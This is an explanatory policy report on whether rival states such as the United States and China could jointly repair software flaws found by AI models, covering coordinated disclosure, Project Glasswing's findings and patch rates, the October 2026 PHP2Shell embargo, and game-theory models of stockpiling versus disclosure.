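# Joint repair of AI-found software flaws by rival states

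## What would it mean for rival states to fix AI-found flaws together?

Joint repair means that two or more governments work together to fix flaws in software their countries all depend on. This is difficult for rival states because the flaw a government wants removed from its own hospitals' systems may be the same one its spies would use to break into the other side's.

The question arises because rival states run so much of the same software. The American AI company Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, runs most of the world's servers. Chinese and American companies both build on it. Huawei and other Chinese firms back openEuler, a Linux distribution (a complete, packaged version of the system). openEuler (2026) counted more than 6.31 million users at the end of February 2026. It had also connected its security notices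 to OSV, a common data format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. The two countries therefore share a good deal of code and some of the means of reporting its flaws.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software, hardware or a cryptographic scheme that an attacker can use to break its security, for example by reading data, altering it or knocking a system offline. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines that have it installed. Engineers therefore use the word remediation for the whole repair, from confirming the flaw to writing, releasing and installing the patch.

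Most people who find flaws in good faith follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publish it once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that the few who know about it keep it secret. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers can read about it. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Neither the embargo nor the deadline addresses rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently, or stockpiling, in which a government keeps a flaw secret to use for spying or attack.

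Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that an engineer in Shanghai and another in Chicago can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), many kinds of organisation may assign numbers, including software makers, open-source projects, independent researchers and national response teams. The catalogue only names flaws. The US standards agency NIST points out that the bodies that assign numbers do not help anyone to patch.

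Emergency response teams (CERTs, also called CSIRTs) date from November 1988, when the Morris worm, a graduate student's experimental program, paralysed computers across the United States. Fifteen days later, Carnegie Mellon University had a coordination centre, CERT/CC, funded by the Pentagon's research agency (Skierka, Morgus and colleagues, *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers*, 2015). Such teams receive reports of flaws and attacks, check them and coordinate the response. Many countries now have a national team, such as China's CNCERT/CC, that also serves as the point of contact for its counterparts abroad. These teams seldom repair flaws themselves. According to CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, the software's maker prepares the patch, while a coordinator passes reports along and develops advice and temporary workarounds.

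### Why the question became pressing in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would lend the model to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The company also warned that others would soon have the same ability. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report published later that year by the Washington think tank, says most assessments suggest that China either has such models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. If so, rival governments will soon be using AI to search the same code, and each will have a fair chance of finding flaws that the other leaves open for its own use. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 17 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected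 that a private company was choosing which of the world's critical infrastructure to defend first. They called for globally coordinated frameworks for auditing such models, but not for repairing the flaws the models find.

### One flaw, two hospitals

The repair of an imaginary open-source library called Pixfold can serve as an example. Anyone may read its code, copy it and build it into other programs. Pixfold unpacks compressed medical images, and two volunteers maintain it. A hospital in Ohio has it on a server that runs Red Hat's version of Linux, and a hospital in Sichuan has it on one that runs openEuler. The staff of neither hospital have heard of it. Pixfold does not check whether the length stated in an image file is correct, so a file with a false length makes it write past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker who sends such a file can take over the server.

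An American AI company, the finder, has its model search Pixfold's source code for flaws. The model produces a file that crashes the library. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this a candidate, meaning a crash or hypothesis that nobody has yet examined. An outside security firm then reproduces the crash, decides that the flaw is real and serious, and writes a report. Anthropic (2026) describes the same process for many of its own findings and has hired six such firms to carry it out. It says that human review limits the pace of every later step.

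On January 11, 2027, the company privately sends the two volunteers (the "vendor" in disclosure jargon) the report with a suggested patch attached, which starts the embargo. Its length depends on who found the flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the old 90-day deadline at the start of 2027 with 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, plus 14 more days on request if the maintainers are making progress. If the maintainers have not answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, which can be an emergency response team. OpenAI, by contrast, usually waits for the maintainer's explicit consent before publishing, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. Suppose Pixfold's flaw falls under the 30-day rule, so the volunteers have until February 10.

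They work quickly, and by January 25 they have corrected the length check, tested the fix and obtained a CVE number. If they published at once, every distribution that includes Pixfold would have to start building and testing its own update while attackers read the same announcement. So they first write to linux-distros, a private mailing list for people who maintain Linux distributions, and propose to publish on February 1. The list's rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, limit embargoes to 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Members may use what they learn only to get the issue fixed for their own users or, in rare cases, to protect their distribution's own most essential machines. As of May 2025 the members included Red Hat, Microsoft, Amazon and the Russian distribution ALT Linux, but not openEuler.

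On February 1 the volunteers publish the patch and Red Hat releases its update the same day. openEuler's engineers learn of the flaw from the public notice, along with everyone else, including attackers who study code changes to find the flaws they fix. In 2023 openEuler took about seven days to fix high-impact flaws and 14 to fix medium ones, according to *linux-distros membership application of openEuler* (Xu, 2023). At the seven-day pace, its update for Pixfold comes out on February 8. It could take longer if openEuler carried a modified copy of the library, as it does of the Linux kernel, because its engineers would also have to adapt the patch.

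The last step is for the deployers, here the technicians who look after the two servers, to install the update. This requires a restart, during which no doctor can open a scan, so both hospitals wait for a quiet night. Ohio installs the update on February 6 and Sichuan on February 20. The AI company normally withholds the full technical details until 30 days after the patch, here March 3, to allow for such delays. Once those details are public, a hospital that still hasn't installed the update is in a worse position than it was in January.

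### What an agreement could add

The Sichuan hospital received a free repair for a flaw that an American company found, without a treaty or any government action, because the patch was public and both countries used the same software. An agreement on joint repair can therefore add only what public release leaves out: advance notice, shared sorting of reports, help with installation, and a promise not to exploit the flaw while it is being repaired.

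In the Pixfold case, advance notice would have helped close a gap of about a week, from February 1 to February 8, when the flaw was public and openEuler had no update. openEuler has asked for such notice. In October 2023 Aron Xu applied on its behalf to join the linux-distros list, reporting more than 4.5 million installations and arguing that membership would make a real difference to patching. The list's manager, who posts as Solar Designer, judged that openEuler almost met the nine criteria but should not join for now. Igor Seletskiy (2023), who runs the company behind another distribution, raised another worry the same day: Chinese law, as he read it, would require a Chinese member to report flaws to its government within two days. Solar Designer (2023) doubted that American sanctions on Huawei applied to the list at all. The fear was that people would stop posting to it if openEuler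 joined, whatever the lawyers thought. To the objection that all such lists leak, Solar Designer replied that the 14-day limit removes the information's long-term value for attacks. That reasonably answers the concern about stockpiling, but is less convincing for an intelligence service that needs only a weekend to use a flaw.

Shared sorting deals with another kind of waste, duplicate reports. If a Chinese laboratory's model finds the Pixfold flaw in the same week, the two volunteers get two differently worded reports, and someone has to notice that both describe the same mistake. Duplicates are common even within a single company. Anthropic lowered its published totals in November 2026 after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. A clearinghouse, which collects reports, removes duplicates, ranks them and passes them on, could spare maintainers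 some of this work. It would first have to see both sides' findings, including those with no patch.

Help with installation would shorten the delay from February 8 to February 20 in Sichuan, and the shorter delay in Ohio. The help could be a tested package, a workaround for servers that cannot restart, or a warning that one national response team sends to the other, which passes it on to hospitals. None of this requires American engineers to work on Chinese hospital computers. For old equipment that nobody has updated in years, this help may matter more than advance notice.

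Of the things joint repair adds, only the promise not to exploit the flaw has to come from governments, not engineers. From January 11 until each hospital installs the update, anyone who knows of the flaw can use it. A government may learn of it through advance notice, through rediscovery by its own AI or, after February 1, from the news. A faster patch shortens that period, but the hospitals depend on the promise until it ends, and each government would have trouble checking that the other had kept its promise.

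### Five degrees of cooperation

Proposals for joint repair differ mainly in what the two sides share and how early they share it. The numbered list below runs from the loosest arrangement to the closest.

1. Parallel repair with public release. Each country finds and fixes flaws by itself and publishes the patches for everyone. The Pixfold story is an example. It needs no agreement, only that both sides go on publishing.
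2. Advance notice of patches. One side gives the other's distributors a finished patch some days before the public gets it. openEuler would have its update ready on February 1. The recipient does learn of the flaw early, but only when a fix exists and the embargo has days left to run.
3. Exchange of unpatched flaws. The other side hears of the flaw on or near January 11. Its engineers can help write the patch, and its hospitals can switch off the affected feature in the meantime. It also holds a means of attack for which no fix yet exists.
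4. Shared access to the AI tools that find flaws. Chinese engineers would run the American model on their own software, or the reverse. Project Glasswing does this among private organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join the first 50 or so. The company has tied the project to keeping the United States and its allies ahead in AI, which makes China an unlikely partner on present terms.
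5. Joint repair teams or funds. Engineers from both countries work on the same flaws, or both governments pay for the work. A small private precedent for the fund is the $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source security bodies in April 2026.

A higher degree means closer cooperation, but not always greater risk. Paying for a third maintainer at Pixfold through a fund would be degree 5 and would give neither government information about an unpatched flaw, whereas degree 3 involves sharing that information. The four additions do not each belong to a single degree. Help with installation could accompany any of them, even the first. Shared sorting amounts to degree 3 whenever the reports concern flaws without a patch, unless the clearinghouse can keep those reports secret from both governments. A promise not to exploit flaws would be worth having at every degree. It is hard to see an agreement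 lasting without one from degree 2 upwards, where one side tells the other about a flaw before the public hears of it.

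## How many flaws is AI finding, and are they being fixed?

AI systems found tens of thousands of candidate flaws in open-source software in the first eight months of 2026, and maintainers fixed a few hundred of them. Most of the public figures warrant some caution because they come from Anthropic, which built the model that found the flaws.

### What Mythos Preview found

The original partners in Project Glasswing mostly searched their own code. Anthropic reported that by May 22, about six weeks after the launch, they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check much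 of this because Anthropic is withholding the details until the patches are widely installed.

The company has published more about open-source software. Its model scanned over 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic's six outside firms, and occasionally its own staff, then examined 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. If the same rate holds for the rest, the scan has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an attack that would let someone forge the certificate of a bank's website, and wolfSSL has since fixed the flaw.

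Maintainers rate the findings as less serious than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among published findings rated by both, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes and maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. He also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequence, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate measured on 1,752, and the rate may be lower for curl because its code is unusually well tested.

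Outside tests support the claim that the model is strong, but they don't verify the flaw counts. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulations of multi-step attacks. Completing a range shows that a model can break into a network, but it is little evidence of how many unknown flaws the model would find in Linux. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and thought there was something fishy about data with so many flaws and so few patches. Mozilla's comparison doesn't settle whether Mythos is better than other companies' models, since the older model it used was also Anthropic's.

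### How few have a patch

Schneier's second complaint is easier to examine because Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. Garrity reviewed the ledger again when the project was nearly five months old.

| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22, 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
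|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 (ledger) or 421 (dashboard) |

Garrity could not reconcile the two figures for patches. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which may explain part of the difference. By either figure, maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the candidates. The later totals are also somewhat too high because they predate Anthropic's November correction for duplicates. When they were compiled, the ledger marked only two duplicates.

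Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger showed as fixed. These make up about 9% of the ledger, roughly what a true-positive rate of 91% would predict, so they don't quite support Garrity, who cited them to question the company's claim that over nine in ten findings are real. Most of the other entries still awaited a fix, so the withdrawn share could rise.

The patch count was low in May partly because most maintainers were still within the 90 days that Anthropic then allowed them, and because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But patching has been slow since then too. Even by the dashboard's higher figure, maintainers patched 324 flaws in a little over three months, or about a hundred a month. At that rate, they would need more than a year and a half to clear the roughly 2,000 reports still open, even if no new ones arrived. The counts also don't show whether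 any hospital has installed the patches.

### Where the work piles up

The first delay is in confirming the flaws. By May the outside firms had examined fewer than a third of the candidates that the model rated serious, and another 827 serious flaws had been confirmed but not yet reported to a maintainer. Delay can also make a report redundant. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

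Some maintainers asked to skip this stage and receive the model's findings directly. Anthropic sent them 1,129 unvetted reports, about 70% of everything it had reported by May 22. This shortens the wait but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. On average, they take two weeks to patch a serious flaw.

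In the three and a half months from July 1, 2026, the security team for PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, published 15 vulnerabilities. It closed about seven times as many reports, 106, because they were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) acknowledges that there was still a backlog. AI has made reports easier to write but no easier to reject, because a crash that doesn't reproduce takes the team as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The team also uses AI, including Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI system for security research, which traces a reported attack through PHP's code and groups reports that share a cause. A person still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch.

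Waiting for people with the right knowledge seems to delay fixes more than a lack of tools does. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, rather than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the speed to customers owning the code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The customers' flaws may also have been easier to fix. Still, the quality of the AI can't easily explain why patching was so much faster with the public model.

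If Chinese laboratories joined American ones in searching the same libraries and did nothing else, maintainers would face a longer backlog of reports. Paying for more maintainers, or for people to check reports before maintainers receive them, would shorten the backlog for both countries. When Anthropic opened Glasswing in June to new organisations in over 15 countries (though not China), it likewise said it meant to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

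### The same code on both sides

China and the United States would gain nearly equally from repairing the most basic open-source components. A fault in PHP's memory management, for example, is the same in both countries, and the same correction fixes it. PHP runs on some 70% of the world's websites. It is also inside equipment whose owners may never have heard of it. Adrian Sanabria, who writes about security, has listed twelve-year-old D-Link home routers, Cisco appliances and network storage boxes among the places where it turns up.

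China and the United States still share software flaws as China replaces American software with its own. A Chinese ministry that moves from Windows to openEuler no longer depends on Microsoft for patches, but it now runs the Linux kernel and the libraries that come with a Linux distribution, which American companies also use. The shared flaws are therefore increasingly in open-source projects, where either side can read the code and the shortage of maintainers is worst. Replacement does reduce the overlap in commercial products, and modified copies of open-source code become less like the original over time.

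China can probably find many of these flaws without access to Mythos. CSIS cited assessments that support this, and Anthropic forecast in June 2026 that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Less capable models can also find some important flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. A Chinese team can use such models to search published code even if no one in America tells it where to look.

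### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026, a flaw in shared code had to be repaired under an embargo with close to 100 participants. No rival governments took part, but a joint arrangement between them would have to manage the same kind of advance notice.

In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. A developer fixing one of its findings noticed signs of a different problem, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP limits how much memory each web request may use. If a request reached that limit while PHP was still preparing data, PHP could later treat the half-prepared data as valid, which corrupts memory. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit this, but found no way to do it. Every fix it devised either broke existing programs, gave attackers a new way to knock servers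 offline, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation has since called the delay a structural failure.

AI-assisted auditors then showed how the memory problem could be exploited. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits later reports with revealing the full danger. On July 30 the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported that an attacker could use the problem to run their own programs on a server. With one common setup, the attack needed no password and worked on default settings. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz reported it on August 24. A related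 second flaw involved memory left over from a previous visitor's request. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

The repair took ten weeks. Three developers whom the foundation pays full time had to find every place in PHP's code where the faulty pattern occurred, since missing one would have meant another emergency release. The patch then had to reach users. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian, Red Hat or the Docker Hub library of ready-made packages. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team gave distributors the patch early and helped adapt it for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz approached large cloud hosts that the team didn't know. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update.

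The coordinators had planned to publish on October 22. The secret began to slip six days before that:

- On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw for itself. It used its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gives this account in Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The next day it received the full details.
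- On Saturday, October 17, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, four days before any patch was public, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- On Tuesday, October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts to build the attack, as Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. It could not publish at once, because distributors were still packaging the fix.
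- On Wednesday, October 21, at 07:41 UTC, Chainguard published its patched version, more than six hours before everyone else. From then on an attacker could work out the flaw from the fix while most PHP users still had nothing to install. The coordinated release followed at 14:00.

Lorenc defended the early release, saying the flaw had been easy to find, much was already public, and other security companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, replied that they had seen people probing and trying, but no working attack. Barnes sided with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe protects nobody. Amazon's record partly supports Lorenc, since at least one attacker was at work before the leak. Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about whether Chainguard warned anyone. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately,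 while Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. Others spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to confirm they had it. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that banks in Japan went offline. By the next day Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, and German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded. Attacks later worked against decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract them, but in late October Sanabria knew of no real breach and thought that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. The November 4 Tom's Hardware headline on Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers, which is hard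 to reconcile with those reports. By December 3 Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the profession had overreacted.

### Did the embargo hold?

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded that the embargo largely worked and probably saved many servers. That is fair for the first ten weeks. The foundation says that the process worked well until two days before the planned release, and by then the biggest hosts and distributors had the patch. An embargo with many members can evidently last for weeks, even when the flaw is in most of the world's websites.

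It might not have protected anyone against a flaw that was easier to exploit. Whittaker also thought the defenders had been lucky, because these two were hard to exploit. Three months earlier, the website software WordPress, which is written in PHP, had shipped an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site with a single anonymous request. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) recounts that attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later. At that speed, the six hours between Chainguard's release and the coordinated one would have been more than enough time for attackers to start on sites whose owners had no patch to install.

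The known leaks all came from trusted parties: a researcher's hint, a misplaced video and a vendor's decision to disclose early. Adding a rival state's engineers to such a group would risk the flaw reaching an intelligence service, but excluding them would not have kept this flaw secret. The source is unknown only for Amazon's attacker, who Whittaker suggests either stole the details or found the flaw independently. Chainguard's single night of work makes independent discovery believable, although Chainguard knew which program to search. Where independent discovery is that easy, leaving a country out of an embargo delays its repairs without reliably keeping the flaw from its spies.

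The embargo could do least to protect machines that nobody updates. VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 showed versions that the project no longer supports, and only 85,000 had been running the newest releases available before the emergency. The count includes every address found running PHP, some of which an attacker may be unable to enter. Cisco's research group Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. On November 23, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same route into a server.

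## Why would a state help a rival patch, and why would it refuse?

A public patch is available to every country that runs the software, so a government that reports a flaw instead of keeping it for spying also helps its rival. Its decision therefore depends largely on what it gives up by reporting the flaw and what it risks at home by keeping it.

### When keeping a flaw pays

Suppose a government can use a secret flaw to gather intelligence worth V a year. Its own hospitals and banks have the same flaw, and the country loses L if someone else finds it and uses it against them. If the chance of this in any given year is p, the average yearly loss from keeping the flaw secret is p × L. A government that considers only its own interest gains by keeping the flaw secret as long as V is greater than p × L.

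Suppose, for illustration, that V = 10 and L = 100. If p is 0.06, the expected loss is 6 a year, so the government gains a net 4 a year by keeping the flaw. If p is 0.30, the expected loss is 30 and the government loses a net 20 a year by keeping the flaw, so it should report it. The government breaks even at p = V/L, which is 0.10 here.

The size of L matters as much as the probability. If a flaw is in a Chinese industrial controller that no American factory uses, L is close to zero for Washington, so this calculation gives it no reason to report the flaw. States also differ in how much they have to lose. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, suggested that Russia and North Korea might not be concerned with public cybersecurity at all. A government with L = 20 would keep the flaw in the example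 secret until p reached 0.50. China has far more factories, banks and hospitals online than North Korea, so it is a more likely partner in repair.

### Two states with the same choice

Now suppose two rivals each hold a different secret flaw in software that both countries run. For each flaw kept secret, the holder gains 10 a year and the other state loses 10 in stolen secrets (harm H). Each flaw also exposes both countries to third parties, with an expected loss of p × L per country. The table shows the yearly result for one state.

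| This state | Its rival | Result if p = 0.06 | Result if p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | discloses | +4 | −20 |
| discloses | discloses | 0 | 0 |
| keeps | keeps | −12 | −60 |
| discloses | keeps | −16 | −40 |

At p = 0.06 the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by 4 if it keeps its flaw rather than disclosing it, whatever the other does, so both keep their flaws and end up at −12, when they could have had 0 by both disclosing. An agreement to disclose would benefit both, but each would be tempted to break it. At p = 0.30 each does better by 20 if it discloses, whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement or any trust in the other.

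The dilemma arises when V is between p × L and H + 2 × p × L. If V is above that range, the two states are better off when both keep their flaws secret, so they gain nothing from an agreement to disclose. A government may believe it is in that position if it thinks it spies much better than its rival.

When both states hold the same flaw, however, either can end the danger alone by reporting it, and with these numbers either would want to. Even at p = 0.06, a state that keeps the flaw gains 10, loses 10 in secrets and faces a further expected loss of 6. But neither state knows the other has it. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that states are more likely to consider disclosing a flaw that more than one of them knows, and proposes a cryptographic method for finding such overlaps without revealing the rest of either stockpile.

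Published models give less reason to expect cooperation than the table does. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two states that may find the same flaw, neither knowing whether the other already has it. Holding the flaw alone is worth 1 minus δ, a social cost between 0 and 1 that represents the crime and general insecurity that follow when nobody repairs the flaw. Two equally skilled states face a prisoner's dilemma when δ is above zero and below one third. Above one third, they face a game of chicken, in which each state would rather disclose the flaw than have both stockpile it, but would most like the other to disclose it. Mutual disclosure is stable only when δ is exactly 1.

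The difference comes from the upper limit Moore and colleagues set on δ. In the table's terms, p × L can never exceed V, which excludes the case where p is 0.30. That limit was reasonable in 2010, when the best evidence they had indicated a rediscovery rate near 10%.

In the model, as rediscovery becomes more likely, governments put up with much less harm at home before one of them discloses a flaw. For equally skilled states, the equations imply that both keep stockpiling until δ, the measure of that harm, passes (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the chance that the second state finds the flaw too. The threshold is 0.82 when r is 0.1, 0.33 when r is 0.5, and 0.11 when r is 0.8.

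A state can also exploit a flaw for a while and then report it. *Disclose or Exploit?*, by Chen, Han and colleagues, models two countries that choose how long to exploit each flaw in a series, with a reward for whichever reports it first. In the simulations, a country that chose the timing by the paper's method did better than one that always disclosed or always exploited. However, the payoff formulas leave out damage from the rival's attacks, so they probably overstate the benefit of exploitation.

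Repeated dealings, the textbook solution to a prisoner's dilemma, work badly here. They rely on each side being able to punish the other next time for cheating, but neither state can see which flaws the other has kept secret, so it may not know that there is anything to punish.

### How often do two finders hit on the same flaw?

Estimates from before AI of how often different people find the same flaw vary with where researchers looked. Andy Ozment found that other people independently re-reported about 8% of Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 before they became public, according to Moore and colleagues. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such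 a stockpile in a year. The same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities have at least two discoverers within a year.

The RAND figure is the closest to what a spy agency would want to know because it comes from flaws that people were keeping secret. But it can miss flaws that a second finder also kept secret. Herr and his colleagues had far more data, but public bug trackers cover flaws that many people look for and want credit for finding.

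By the spring of 2026, Linux kernel maintainers were describing a new pattern in which different people found the same flaws at nearly the same time. Willy Tarreau, who handles the kernel's security reports, said that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Duplicates, which he said had never happened before, were now arriving daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. New kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* states that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

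The closest thing to a rate of duplicate reports comes from Samba, a program for sharing files with Windows computers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Samba developer Bagnall (2026) guessed that the project receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. He added that the invalid reports all seemed to be invalid in different ways.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, had AI models scan the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 known flaws that the models found, 134 turned up in every run, compared with only 14% of the reports that matched no known flaw. Separate searches seem more likely to agree on real flaws than on false alarms. But Snyk's list of known flaws came from its own scanner, so it may contain few that are hard to find. Repeated runs agreed less closely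 in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026). Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws found across two runs turned up in both.

For rival states, the overlap between different models matters more. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 published vulnerabilities that AI had originally discovered. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and models from five other families each found at least 50 in one of the two test settings. A model that finds 65 of the 95 and one that finds 50 must share at least 20, nearly a third of the first model's total, and the true overlap is probably larger. Together the ten models found 84. Because AI had already found all 95, we can learn little from the test about flaws that AI usually misses.

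The hardest flaws may be less likely to be found twice. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws connected with Claude Mythos Preview when told which file to search. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, found none. The sample is small, and newer models are already in use. Still, a spy agency has good reason to keep the flaws that ordinary tools miss, so others are probably less likely to find its best ones than the duplicate reports arriving at Samba and the kernel suggest.

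A rediscovery rate also should not be used directly as p, because most of the people in these figures reported what they found, and p covers only finders who attack. If the total rediscovery rate is 0.30 a year and one finder in five is hostile, p is 0.06, and the state still does better by keeping the flaw.

### Does AI empty the stockpiles or refill them?

The other four finders in five do reduce the stockpile's value, because they get the flaw patched. If p is the yearly chance of a hostile finder and q that of an honest one, a flaw lasts 1/(p + q) years on average, and keeping it is worth (V − p × L)/(p + q) in total. With p at 0.06 and no honest finders, that comes to about 67. Adding honest finders at q = 0.24 lowers it to about 13. Defenders using AI can therefore destroy four fifths of a flaw's value without giving its holder any reason to report it, because the holder still gains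 4 a year while the flaw lasts.

Eoyang, a former Pentagon deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy, argues in *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* that attackers can no longer count on a way into a system lasting until they want to use it, because defenders find and patch flaws faster. She recalls a National Security Agency (NSA) official telling her that cyber operations break your heart when the target patches the hole the night before.

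The counterclaim is that the same AI can find new flaws to replace the ones that are patched. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a state with such a model would almost by definition find vulnerabilities no one else knows of. He expected the state to use them for quiet intelligence work. How long a state can keep finding replacements depends on how many flaws there are. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that if a program contains thousands of them, patching one makes no noticeable difference.

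Recent work on Firefox suggests that many software flaws remain undiscovered. Early in 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on about 6,000 of the browser's source files for two weeks and filed 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities. Within months Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla find hundreds more, even though experts had been testing the browser for decades. A government with a better model than its rival's could presumably have kept many of these flaws for itself.

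Both claims can be true. A stockpile's size is roughly the number of flaws a state adds each year divided by the share it loses. A state that adds 20 and loses 6% ends up with about 333. If AI raises the loss to 30% but lets the state add 100, it still has about 333, though they turn over much faster.

A state also has less reason to keep a particular flaw when it can easily find another, because V is only what it loses by giving that one up. If it can find an equally good way in next week, V might fall from 10 to 3, and then keeping the flaw is no longer worthwhile once p passes 0.03. Intelligence agencies therefore give up less by helping. But when flaws are abundant, disclosing one also helps the rival less, because hundreds remain. Repairs make hospitals little safer unless they come in large numbers.

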